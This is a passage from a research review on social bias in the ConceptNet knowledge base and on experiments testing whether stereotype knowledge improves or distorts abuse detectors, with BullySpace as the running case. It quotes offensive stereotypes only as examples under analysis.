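The regard classifier found about 70% of the prejudiced statements, but about two thirds of the statements it flagged were not prejudiced. Dividing precision by recall shows that people called about half as many statements in this sample prejudiced as the regard classifier did, and about twice as many as the sentiment classifier did. Because the regard classifier overcounted prejudice and the sentiment classifier undercounted it, the similarity of the two overall rates, 3.4% and 4.5%, is weak evidence that either is accurate.

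The human labels were also somewhat unreliable. The workers' agreement on ConceptNet had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are noisy but defend them as usable proxies that did better than the keyword list.

The entry for "british" shows one way the measure can go wrong. The phrases behind its negative labels include "barking mad", "actual bodily harm" and "accident and emergency", which are expressions used in Britain. Few of the phrases are opinions about British people. Mehrabi and colleagues nevertheless present the word as a case of extreme overgeneralization, and Gruet lists British people among the groups that the data disfavors. ConceptNet's documentation says that its HasContext relation links a word to a topic, technical field or regional dialect, as when "arvo" is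 linked to Australia. In version 5.8, the terms with "british" as their context include "flick knife", "piss artist" and "sickle cell anaemia", the last presumably for its spelling.

The audit therefore probably counted some dictionary labels as prejudice, though Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how many. The negative phrases for "female" are also mixed. "Weaker sex" is demeaning, "cervical cancer" is a medical fact, and "admonitrix" is an obscure word for a woman who admonishes.

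### Would "lipstick is used by girls" count?

The opposite mistake matters more for BullySpace. No published test appears to have run its assertions through these classifiers, but the method suggests they would miss stereotypes such as "lipstick is used by girls." Masking reduces that sentence to "lipstick is used by" followed by a blank. The remaining words are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so VADER should label the sentence neutral, and the regard classifier probably would too. The same applies to the volunteers' statements that a girl can do housework and a boy can wrestle.

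A better classifier would not solve this problem, because the sentence is a stereotype only because of the group it names, which the audit masks. After masking, a statement that girls use lipstick looks exactly like a statement that actors use it. Masking is a reasonable precaution when checking whether a sentence insults someone, but it removes the evidence needed to tell whether the sentence assigns an activity to one sex. The disparity measure doesn't help, because it starts from the same labels.

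*StereoDetect* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training programs to recognize stereotypes, likewise treats stereotypes and bias as different concepts that need separate datasets. A stereotype can be flattering or bland, so ConceptNet could contain thousands of bland ones and still score low in the audit by Mehrabi and colleagues.

This may be why accounts of the gender results disagree. Gruet writes that the results showed women were seen more negatively than men. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of research on social bias in knowledge graphs, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) write that the same study found no significant difference for gender. Mehrabi and colleagues themselves describe both female and male words as overgeneralized. Even a clear answer would show only how favorably ConceptNet's statements portray women and men, not how firmly ConceptNet ties women to makeup and men to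 sport, which determined a message's "girl" and "boy" scores in BullySpace.

The audit also left out gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people, the group BullySpace was about. Its gender list includes "bride", "groom" and "schoolgirl", but no word for any of them. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover every group, giving non-binary people as an example. Four years later, *StereoDetect* still described research on stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people as "quite limited". So the best-known figures for bias in ConceptNet are not evidence either way about the stereotypes most relevant to a taunt about a wig.

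### What a model learned from ConceptNet

Mehrabi and colleagues next looked at COMeT, a model that generates new commonsense statements. Its developers started with GPT, an early language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on ConceptNet assertions. Given a concept and a relation, COMeT completes the assertion. Mehrabi and colleagues prompted it with the same target words and kept its ten best completions for each of 34 relations, about 112,000 statements in all.

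Some of COMeT's completions were ugly, including (muslim, Causes, terrorism), (mexican, Causes, poverty) and (policeman, Causes, death). On average, about a quarter of its statements about the religious words had negative regard. Overall, 78.2% of its statements were neutral by regard and 62.6% by sentiment, compared with about 96% and 95% in ConceptNet. Pei Zhou, one of the researchers, told Gruet that bias in the data "tends to be amplified" by such models.

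That comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of amplification. First, COMeT had to complete every relation for every word, including what a Mexican or a Muslim "causes", a question that ConceptNet's contributors may never have answered. It also could not output the synonyms and translations that make so much of ConceptNet neutral. Second, GPT had been trained on a great deal of other text before it was trained on ConceptNet, so some of the associations may have come from that text.

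To get closer to the cause, the researchers also removed every assertion that either classifier had labeled positive or negative, and trained a new COMeT on the neutral remainder with the same settings. By the automatic measures, the share of neutral statements barely rose, from 62.6% to 63.2% by sentiment and from 78.2% to 78.6% by regard. Crowdworkers who rated about 1,000 statements from each model saw a larger improvement. They also judged whether each statement was valid common sense, which the table calls quality.

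| Category | Rated neutral, before → after (%) | Quality, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 55.7 → 60.2 | 41.0 → 30.1 |
| Religion | 43.5 → 51.8 | 55.5 → 45.4 |
| Gender | 56.4 → 58.9 | 63.9 → 60.3 |
| Profession | 57.0 → 62.2 | 72.7 → 73.0 |
| Overall | 55.8 → 60.5 | 55.8 → 49.9 |

The trial is evidence that filtering the knowledge COMeT learned from made its output somewhat less polarized, as judged by people. But people still judged about 40% of the filtered model's statements to be favorable or unfavorable, although the filter was designed to remove all such examples from the training data. These statements could have come from GPT's earlier training, from assertions that the classifiers missed, or from neutral assertions that the model combined into polarized ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

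The filter also lowered overall quality by 5.9 points, and by about ten points each for origin and religion. This may be partly because it removes every statement with an emotional tone, including true ones. For religion, the variance in neutral sentiment between the target words increased from 69 to 104, so by that measure the model treated them less equally.

Gender showed the smallest gain in neutrality, 2.5 points. This is consistent with many gender stereotypes being neutral in tone and passing through the filter, though a single trial can't establish that. Filtering ConceptNet this way before merging it with BullySpace would probably have left in the link between lipstick and girls.

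A story-writing model produced similarly troubling output. For some religious targets, 60% of the sentences in its stories were negative. The model's developers trained it on both ConceptNet and ATOMIC, another commonsense collection, so the stories are weaker evidence about ConceptNet itself.

### How harmful assertions got in

ConceptNet's maintainers had been removing harmful material for years before the audit. According to the release notes for ConceptNet 5.5.5, from 2017, they removed harmful assertions that came from "disruptive or confused" OMCS volunteers. Earlier filters had caught some of these assertions, but stopped matching them when the project changed how it represented terms.

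The notes for ConceptNet 5.8, released in 2020, describe a different problem, which came from definitions imported from Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary. A dictionary can properly explain that a word is an offensive name for a group, but ConceptNet reduced that explanation to a link between the slur and the group. Because the link worked in both directions, someone who looked up an ordinary word could get a list of hateful synonyms.

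For version 5.8, Robyn Speer, the project's maintainer, changed the import so that it could exclude definitions that Wiktionary labels as offensive or as slurs. Because Wiktionary applies these labels inconsistently, Speer also extended a manual list of blocked links. The filtering made no significant difference to ConceptNet's scores on tests of word meaning. COMeT lost quality in the later trial, but Mehrabi and colleagues had removed a much broader set of links than Speer did, including praise, criticism and unpleasant facts as well as insults. Speer admitted to not having checked everything and to being able to check properly only in English.

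One insult that slipped through was still there in 2026. The version 5.8 entry for "british" classed the British as a type of "pansies", an old taunt about effeminate men. The entry draws on OMCS volunteers, players of a word game called Verbosity, several editions of Wiktionary and other sources, but it does not attribute this link to any of them.

Where a bad assertion came from affects what a maintainer can do about it. Maintainers can catch vandals and jokers by looking for contributors who leave many strange entries. One ConceptNet assertion that Mehrabi and colleagues quote, that a grandmother is capable of forwarding "numerous annoying prayer emails", reads like a joke. Another, that a church is used for brainwashing, could be a prank or a sincere belief. Imported slurs often come with a warning label that software can use.

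Sincere stereotypes are harder to identify because no label marks them as suspect. The volunteers who wrote that girls do housework, for example, were probably trying to help. According to ConceptNet's FAQ, isolated falsehoods are inevitable but acceptable, because machine learning copes well with errors that are not systematic. But a shared stereotype is a systematic error, and methods such as AnalogySpace tend to reinforce it.

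Removing slurs can also make harassment detection harder, because a program that looks for abuse needs to know which words are insulting names for which groups. The Wiktionary import went wrong by keeping the link between a slur and a group but dropping the label "offensive". Speer's filter made ConceptNet safer for general use, but a moderation tool might do better with both the link and its label.

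### Version 4 and version 5.7

None of these percentages applies directly to BullySpace, which used ConceptNet 4. In the notes for 5.5.5, Speer calls the move from version 4 to version 5 a thorough redesign. Version 4 came before the Wiktionary import, so the slur definitions that Speer removed in 2020 could not have reached BullySpace by that route. Version 4 would also have lacked the dialect labels that inflated the count for "british". It could still have contained harmful statements from OMCS volunteers, unless the filters of the time caught them.

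Without the dictionary material, volunteers' opinions would have made up a larger share of ConceptNet. That could make the rate in version 4 higher than 3.4%, but the loss of false alarms and imported slurs would lower it. Only an audit of version 4 could show whether the rate was higher or lower, and nobody appears to have published one.

ConceptNet has changed little since the audit. Speer (2021) announced leaving Luminoso, the company that had hosted the project's site, and said that the site would no longer be updated, but promised that ConceptNet would continue elsewhere. The front page of the ConceptNet wiki was last edited in May 2021. Old versions also remain in use. In 2026, PyKEEN, a software library for research on knowledge graphs, was still set up to download ConceptNet 5.7, the version that Mehrabi and colleagues audited and the last one before Speer added a filter for slurs.

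### Other audits

Few researchers have examined commonsense knowledge in the same way. Kraft and Usbeck found 18 papers on social bias at any stage of making or using knowledge graphs, and only the one by Mehrabi and colleagues measured the tone of statements. Most of the others are about encyclopedic collections such as Wikidata, where about 70% of the entries for people are for men and 20% are for women, with no gender given for most of the rest. One study in the survey converted Wikidata into vectors, searched for analogies, and found that the highest-scoring one was "woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson".

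The analogy method comes closer to measuring the kind of stereotype found in BullySpace, because it measures which sex is associated with which occupation, regardless of whether the occupation sounds good or bad. But Kraft and Usbeck point out that other high-scoring analogies looked much less stereotypical and that the study did not systematically rate them. They criticize the field for accepting a measure as valid when its results match familiar stereotypes. They want measures of gender bias to separate hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which a count of negative statements would miss or record as favoritism. They also recommend that maintainers of knowledge bases document who contributed and how the material was selected.

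An older proposal could have helped auditors find the neutral stereotypes directly. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, which appeared on a preprint server in 2025 but seems to be a much earlier study, points out that stereotypes can be hidden among the "objective" facts in a knowledge base. It proposes collecting the actions that people associate with each gender to make these beliefs explicit. An auditor could use such a list to search for statements like "lipstick is used by girls", even if they don't sound unpleasant.

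By 2026 attention had largely moved to models. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) is a multilingual audit of stereotypes in large language models. Researchers still record stereotypes as graphs, but now they do it to test models. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) builds a graph from 1,831 items in StereoSet and a similar collection, CrowS-Pairs, and uses the material to examine image generators. The graph contains 1,114 chains in which one stereotype leads to another, such as manager to male to strong. BullySpace made a similar connection from mascara to girls, but the program was meant to rely on it.

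## Experiments that give detectors knowledge of stereotypes

The BullySpace team used stereotypes deliberately and had a good argument for it. A program without information about stereotypes is unlikely to detect the insult in "she will be good at pressing my shirt", so removing that information could mainly help bullies.

Sap (2021), in *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models*, reports that Perspective, a popular tool that scores text for toxicity, gave "Gay people don't deserve equal rights" about 80% but gave only 38% to "We shouldn't lower our standards just to hire more women", which contains no hostile words but implies that women are less qualified. *ToXCL* (2024), which argues for detecting and explaining toxic speech in one system, also says that implicit abuse is difficult to detect because it relies on stereotypes and indirect language.

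A program could catch some of these insults without knowledge of the stereotype. With enough labeled comments, a classifier could learn that remarks about women pressing shirts are usually insults, or it could use an angry reply as evidence. But memorizing a phrase is little help with a new insult about laundry, and a site has to decide whether to warn the sender before anyone replies. To detect new insults without helpful context, a program needs knowledge of the stereotype or something equivalent. Experiments are needed to test whether supplying it improves detection and how many false alarms it causes.

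### Knowing a stereotype without believing it

The BullySpace team said that it recorded stereotypes without endorsing them. Psychologists draw a similar distinction. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) asked 40 white students to list the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. She then used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to divide them into a more prejudiced and a less prejudiced half. Both halves wrote similar lists. Laziness, for example, appeared on 55% of the more prejudiced students' lists and 75% of the others', but the difference was not statistically significant. Two judges could not reliably tell from the lists which half a student belonged to. With about 20 students in each half, the study could have missed moderate differences, but it is good evidence that people can know a stereotype well without holding the prejudiced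 attitude.

Devine's explanation was that meeting a member of a group brings the stereotype to mind automatically, and that less prejudiced people then deliberately override it. In a further experiment, Devine evoked the stereotype in a way the students could not consciously monitor, then asked them to judge ambiguous behavior by a person of unspecified race. Both the more and the less prejudiced students judged the behavior in line with the stereotype. When students instead listed their thoughts deliberately, only the less prejudiced ones replaced stereotyped thoughts with thoughts about equality. *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes* (Locke, MacLeod and Walker, 1994) criticizes this evidence on several grounds, so Devine's account of the override is less secure than the distinction between knowing a stereotype and believing it.

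A classifier has no beliefs to measure with a questionnaire, so "not believing" a stereotype has to describe how it labels text. The classifier uses the stereotype to interpret remarks that invoke it, but the stereotype does not change its other labels. Such a classifier would flag the remark about pressing a shirt, but not a sentence that criticizes the stereotype. It would also give "my sister is ironing" and "my brother is ironing" the same label.

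By that standard, the team's disclaimer describes the team and not the program, which had no step that could override an association.

### Tying the stereotype to a post

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) records what particular posts imply instead of what people associate with a group in general. Its collection contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites. Three crowdworkers judged whether each post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend and whether it was lewd. If they thought it might be offensive, they also said whether it targeted a group and, if so, named the group and wrote out the implied stereotype. For the sentence about lowering standards, the implied stereotype is that women are less qualified. The collection covers about 1,400 groups and 32,000 different implications.

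A frame for the wig message might mark it as offensive, name gay men as the target, and state the implied claim that gay men are effeminate. BullySpace left the reader to infer the target and the claim. The frame also makes no general claim about lipstick, so a frame for a different post about lipstick can mark that post as harmless.

However, the frames do not solve the problem of identical words, because the crowdworkers judged posts without the surrounding conversation. A taunt and a joke between friends would look the same to them if the wording matched. Brook and Markov cite an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators who could see the conversation labeled 10% of posts abusive, compared with 18% without it. Sap and colleagues also asked whether a post could be offensive "to anyone". They chose this wording because it catches more abuse, but it probably also catches more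 harmless talk.

The workers did say whether the author seemed to belong to the group in question, which could help with reclaimed slurs. They answered yes only 4.6% of the time, and their agreement was poor (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Sap and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce the frames. Annotators had judged about 90% of the posts it labeled offensive to be offensive, and it found 70% of the offensive posts. It was much worse at stating the stereotype. In one joke, a teacher calls a Black student a disgrace to his race for missing the trash can with a paper ball. The annotators explained that the joke assumes Black people are good at basketball, but the model generated "black people are trash". It gave no stereotype for a complaint about all-female casts. A model can therefore label a post correctly but attach a generic insult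 instead of the stereotype the post relies on. The results do not show how often the model over-flagged posts about each group.

### Adding knowledge to a detector

The most direct test of the BullySpace practice is to add stereotypes to a working detector and see whether it improves. In *StereoKG*, Deshpande, Ruiter and colleagues (2022) gathered stereotypes automatically by searching Reddit and Twitter for questions that began with phrases such as "Why are Germans". The resulting graph has 4,722 entries about five nationalities and five religious outlooks, including atheism. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to fill in missing words in this material and then to detect hate speech.

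The first stage worked, although the test sentences came from the same graph used for training. Given 100 stereotypes with a word missing, the model had the right word among its top five guesses 48% of the time, up from 37%. Detection barely changed. Macro F1 (here on a scale from 0 to 100) rose from 69.7 to 70.6 on 862 test tweets and from 60.5 to 60.7 on 2,141 posts from a white supremacist forum, both within the margin of error.

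Most of those posts did not depend on a stereotype about the ten groups, which could have hidden a benefit from adding stereotypes. Deshpande and colleagues therefore picked out the posts that did, but found only nine tweets and 33 forum posts. Adding the stereotypes to a version of RoBERTa already trained on ordinary tweets raised its score on the nine tweets from 72.5 to 73.8, again within the margin of error, and did not improve its score on the forum posts. The earlier training on ordinary tweets had raised the score on the nine tweets by 7.4 points, so it appears to have helped more than the stereotypes did. The samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. The study did not report over-flagging by group, and its graph had no entries devoted to women or gay people.

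Brook and Markov used a large language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the source of knowledge. They asked it to write neutral background for each tweet from hate groups' accounts, including any implied meaning, without mentioning hate speech. Adding the background raised their trained detector's macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.75, a slightly larger gain than ConceptNet vectors had produced. On a set of misogynous memes, the gain was up to six points. How the background was combined with the tweet mattered as much as the background itself. When Gemini rewrote each tweet to include it, the score fell to 0.71. The background also covered people, events and figures of speech, so knowledge of stereotypes may account for little of the gain.

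Earlier gains have been hard to reproduce. Brook and Markov report that a 2018 experiment by Sharifirad and colleagues added facts from ConceptNet and Wikidata and improved accuracy on sexist tweets by about five points. In 2022, Lin reported a ten-point gain in detecting hate after adding Wikipedia descriptions of the people and organizations a tweet mentioned. When Brook and Markov repeated Lin's method on their own split of the tweets, the method lowered the score by two points.

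### Relevant and irrelevant knowledge

Even a reliable gain would not prove that the detector had used the added stereotypes. Extra text can affect how a model learns regardless of its content, so a fair test needs a control that adds the same amount of text unrelated to the post.

The clearest test of this sort comes from research on explaining abuse, where a model has to write out the stereotype a post implies. In *Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation*, Sridhar and Yang (2022) cite BullySpace as an earlier use of ConceptNet against toxic language. They gave BART, a language model that turns one text into another, each post along with the 20 ConceptNet assertions that seemed most relevant to it. Adding ConceptNet raised the similarity in meaning between BART's statements and the annotators' from 0.638 to 0.773 on the Social Bias Frames posts, but left it unchanged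 at 0.909 on a second collection, Latent Hatred. Text that GPT-2 generated from prompts meant to elicit prejudice worked better than ConceptNet on the Social Bias Frames posts, raising the similarity to 0.811.

*Tox-BART* (Yadav, Masud and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ConceptNet experiment and added the placebo. Some models received the 20 assertions ranked most relevant to a post, others received the 20 ranked least relevant, and others received 20 chosen at random. The researchers did the same with StereoKG. The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a model's wording matches what annotators wrote.

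| Added assertions | ConceptNet, Social Bias Frames | ConceptNet, Latent Hatred | StereoKG, Social Bias Frames | StereoKG, Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 38.4 | 72.2 | 38.4 |
| Most relevant | 68.4 | 47.2 | 63.6 | 46.4 |
| Least relevant | 69.0 | 47.4 | 60.3 | 46.9 |
| Random | 69.7 | 48.3 | 60.8 | 47.3 |

On Latent Hatred, adding assertions improved the score by eight to ten points, but random assertions did as well as relevant ones. Without the random assertions for comparison, this would have looked like strong evidence that commonsense knowledge helps. On the Social Bias Frames posts, all the additions lowered the BLEU score. Relevance made a clear difference only with StereoKG assertions on those posts, and even then the model did better with no assertions.

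These results are stronger evidence against the automatic search than against stereotype knowledge. Two annotators checked the top-ranked assertions for 20 posts from each collection and found that few would help to explain the implied stereotype. On a five-point scale, their average ratings for ConceptNet on Latent Hatred were 0.3 and 0.2. StereoKG's ratings there were higher but still low, at 2.35 and 1.15. Since most of the assertions the search retrieved were irrelevant, we can't tell from the experiment what effect the right stereotype would have had. The BullySpace team avoided this problem by writing assertions for the kind of insult it wanted to catch, but this limited its coverage.

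Another result from Yadav and colleagues gives reason to distrust small gains in these scores. They also gave BART labels for each post, such as "obscene" or "threat". When they reversed the label for severe toxicity, BLEU rose from 64.9 to 74.6, higher than with any correct labels. They suggest that labeling a post severely toxic pushes the model to write more explicit statements. That raises the score when the annotators' statements are also explicit, but a detector with the same tendency would flag too many posts.

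### Stereotypes that nobody implied

Explanation models sometimes attribute a stereotype to a post that doesn't imply it. Sridhar and Yang examined 200 posts and found that models with added knowledge rarely missed a stereotype but often produced one where the annotators had written none, though less often than models without added knowledge. One post said that the male contraceptive pill, when it finally arrives, should be red. A model given either ConceptNet assertions or text from GPT-2 answered that women are promiscuous. A version that combined several sources of knowledge correctly left the answer blank. In experiments by Yadav and colleagues, a model responded to "Oh, you mean you're Chinese, right?" with "asian folks are not smart".

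If a detector writes out what a post implies and then uses that statement to label the post, an invented stereotype could cause serious errors. Yadav and colleagues give an example in which adding the implied meaning helped other systems recognize an abusive post. But adding an invented stereotype such as "asian folks are not smart" would make almost any post look hateful, including an innocent question about someone's nationality.

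The wording of the prompt also matters. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model, "What stereotype is propagated by this post", which presupposes that there is one. A safer prompt would allow the answer "none", and a proper test would count how often the model gives that answer for harmless posts about each group. GPT-3.5's answers were also vague, such as "Racist stereotype about black people" for a post implying that Black people steal. When 20 people rated answers for 17 posts, GPT-3.5 identified the target group 49% of the time, compared with 78% for a BART model trained on the task. Yadav and colleagues suspect that safety training made its answers less specific. If so, a vague answer is poor evidence that a model lacks the stereotype.

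*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) proposes using extra knowledge only for comments that seem to need it. Its system sorts comments, sending easy ones to a simple classifier, veiled attacks on a target to a model with added knowledge, and those that depend on context to a slower process built on a language model. This could protect harmless comments from invented stereotypes if the sorting step does not mistake a friendly remark about a group for an attack on it. The paper's stated aim is to balance detection performance against the amount of processing required, and neither measure shows which groups the false alarms affect.

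### Quoting a stereotype and asserting it

People also repeat stereotypes to reject them. A teenager who writes "who says lipstick is only for girls?" uses the same concepts as the bully, and BullySpace, which ignored grammar, would have scored the two messages similarly. Philosophers call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. Confusing the two is a particular problem for detectors with stereotype knowledge, because a sentence that argues against a stereotype often states it more plainly than a veiled insult does.

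In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and Perspective's toxicity score on hateful statements and on replies that experts had written to counter them. One reply counters the statement "Jews are born greedy" by saying that this charge comes from medieval stereotypes. GPT-4 labeled 8.9% of the replies hateful and missed 20% of the hateful statements. Perspective flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the statements.

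The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. In the combined results of this test and a similar one on misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognized as mention. This suggests that the confusion causes some of the false alarms, although some replies may be hard to classify whichever question is asked.

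Unlike most of the experiments on added knowledge, this one measured over-flagging by group. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% for people of color, 4.8% for Muslims, 2.2% for LGBT people and 1.2% for women. BullySpace's design would have suggested the most over-flagging for LGBT people. The comparison is indirect, because rebutting hate speech is different from making a friendly remark about makeup. The replies also quote different claims about each group, which may explain part of the gap.

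In a new prompt, Gligorić and colleagues then explained the difference between use and mention, told GPT-4 that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share of replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The examples alone reduced false alarms to 5.0%, and the instruction alone to 5.4%.

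The new prompt did not remove any stereotype from GPT-4, so knowing stereotypes did not make over-flagging on this scale unavoidable. The prompt added something like the override in Devine's account, a step between recognizing a stereotype and acting on it. Gligorić and colleagues report the improvement for all groups together, so it is unclear whether the gap between groups narrowed. They also warn that the more lenient prompt could let through abuse disguised as a rebuttal.

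## Experiments that trace classifier errors to their source

Gligorić and colleagues changed GPT-4's errors by rewriting its instructions, without altering the stereotypes it had learned. To test whether stereotypes cause errors, a researcher has to change the learned associations and keep the rest of the classifier the same. Robyn Speer ran a simple version of this experiment in 2017 and published it on ConceptNet's blog as *How to make a racist AI without really trying*.

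### Swapping the word vectors

Speer built a sentiment classifier, which scores text as positive or negative, using word vectors. These are lists of numbers learned from a large body of text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Speer trained the classifier on a published list of positive and negative words, then used it to score other words from their vectors. A sentence's score was the average of its words' scores. With GloVe, a set of vectors learned from web pages, "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04 and "Let's go get Mexican food" scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. The training list labeled words with a positive or negative tone, and a name has neither, so the difference between the names' scores almost certainly came from the vectors.

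To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people and calculated an F-value, which compares the variation between the four groups with the variation within them. It should be close to 1 if ethnicity makes no difference. GloVe's F-value was 13.0, so a name's group accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores. Speer then retrained the same classifier on the same word list with other vectors. The F-value rose to 15.6 with word2vec, whose vectors come from news articles, and fell to 3.8 with ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines such vectors with knowledge from ConceptNet. If the number of names was similar, 3.8 corresponds to about 7% of the variation. Numberbatch also gave the most accurate classifier.

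Speer had already debiased Numberbatch, so its improvement doesn't show that statements typed by volunteers are less prejudiced than ordinary web text. The April 2017 release was the first to include a step that finds and removes some racist and sexist associations, adapted from a method by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The tutorial includes no test of Numberbatch without this step, so the improvement could come from the debiasing, from ConceptNet's assertions, or from both. The project also used Speer's lists of names to check for bias when it built new vectors, which may have given Numberbatch an advantage on this test.

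Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, used the same list of positive and negative words but tested words for nationalities and religions instead of first names. Their classifier estimates the probability f(k) that each identity word k is negative. They divide each probability by the total, so that the shares P₁ to Pₜ for t words add up to 1, and calculate

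RNSB = the sum, over all the words, of Pᵢ × log(t × Pᵢ)

The result is zero if every word has the same share. For example, three religions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would score about 0.15. Three religions that all had a probability of 0.9 would score zero, because the measure detects unequal treatment but not hostility that applies equally to all groups.

| Word vectors | Accuracy (Speer) | F-value, names (Speer) | RNSB, nationality | RNSB, religion |
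|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

ConceptNet's vectors were the least biased in both tests, but the tests differed on which vectors were the most biased. Sweeney and Najafian attribute ConceptNet's good result to its mixture of curated sources and do not mention debiasing. Yet as evidence they cite Speer's announcement of the April 2017 release, which introduced the debiasing step. Their result therefore has the same confound. Neither test measured a link like the one between lipstick and girls.

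Speer's experiment shows that changing the word vectors changed how unequally the classifier treated names, because the word list and training method stayed the same. But the classifier relied almost entirely on vectors for single words, whereas a harassment detector learns from whole messages that people have labeled. A month later, in *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google*, Speer reported similar differences in Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, and inferred that it ran on word2vec. Two systems can make similar errors without sharing components, however, and a 2018 correction to the post withdrew the claim.

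### Raising and lowering the bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, came close to running the ideal experiment for hate speech. They strengthened and weakened the stereotypes in a set of word vectors, trained a detector on each version with the same labeled tweets, and checked whether the gap between groups changed with them.

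They measured upstream bias with WEAT, a test modeled on a psychological test of automatic associations. For each word w, the program calculates

s(w) = the average similarity of w to male words − its average similarity to female words

WEAT compares the average s for one set of words, such as science words, with the average for another, such as art words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation. A large positive result means science words lie closer to male words than art words do.

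The team changed this bias in two ways. Before training the vectors, it removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the text. After training, it used an algorithm that pushes "she" and "housekeeper" apart and pulls "she" and "analyst" together. Reversing either method made the vectors more stereotyped than the original ones. Some common debiasing methods, including the one Speer adapted, leave a word's closest neighbors mostly unchanged. The team avoided these methods because it expected them to lower the WEAT score without affecting later errors.

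To measure downstream bias, the researchers labeled about 10,000 test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. They then measured the gaps between tweets about men and tweets about women in the detector's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and recall (the share of hateful tweets it caught). Across all the versions, neither gap had a clear relationship with WEAT. When they analyzed the two methods separately, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the recall gap for versions made by adjusting finished vectors, and a moderate negative one for versions made by editing the text. A Spanish test on hate against women and migrants also showed no consistent pattern.

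This counts against the idea that any gender stereotype in the vectors will make a detector treat the sexes unequally. But the WEAT tests measured links between gender and careers, science or art, which have little to do with whether a tweet is abusive. The choice of vectors also affected the gap between the sexes in a way that WEAT did not capture. With unmodified fastText vectors, a common type, precision was ten points higher for hate against men than for hate against women. With unmodified word2vec vectors, it was four points lower, although the researchers had trained both types on tweets.

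Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested whether the mismatch was the cause. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. For hate speech, they took the words for the upstream test from the tweets, choosing words that occurred unusually often in tweets that were hateful, were about men, sounded African American, and so on. They did the same for another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients."

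For pronouns, correlations between WEAT and the system's bias were between 0.83 and 0.91 with matched words, but close to zero with the standard word lists. For hate speech, they stayed small even with matched words, between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how directly they depend on word associations. A pronoun system has to link "he" to "physician" or "secretary", which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so detection also depends on the rest of the tweet.

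The hate speech results still contain a hint of a weak link. Vectors that tie Black-sounding words to hate should make a detector flag more tweets that sound African American. A larger share of those flags will be wrong, which lowers precision, but the detector will also catch more of the real hate among those tweets, which raises recall. F1, which combines the two, might hardly change. For gender, the same reasoning predicts the reverse pattern, because the matched words tied men to hate. All eight correlations between the matched WEAT scores and the gaps in precision and recall had the predicted sign. This is thin evidence, because only one correlation was statistically significant and the eight are not independent.

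### Comparing pretrained models

Word vectors represent a word the same way in every sentence, while language models such as BERT adjust the representation to the sentence. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured the associations in each model, fine-tuned it to detect toxicity or hate speech, and calculated how often it wrongly flagged harmless text about each group. If bias in a language model leads to over-flagging, the models with the most uneven associations should also have the most uneven false-alarm rates across groups.

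One upstream measure, which compares distances between word vectors, had correlations with detection between −0.12 and 0.28. The other, which checks how readily a model completes "The woman is" with an unpleasant word, had correlations between −0.38 and 0.73. When the researchers replaced the unpleasant words in the distance measure with toxic words from the test comments, all six correlations with detection increased, and their average rose from 0.03 to 0.27. Many were still below about 0.46, the usual threshold for statistical significance with 19 models.

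The comparison is also weaker evidence about cause than the experiments on word vectors. Cao and colleagues used models as their developers had released them, and the models differ in size, design and training text as well as in stereotypes. Any of these other differences could affect false alarms or hide an effect of stereotypes.

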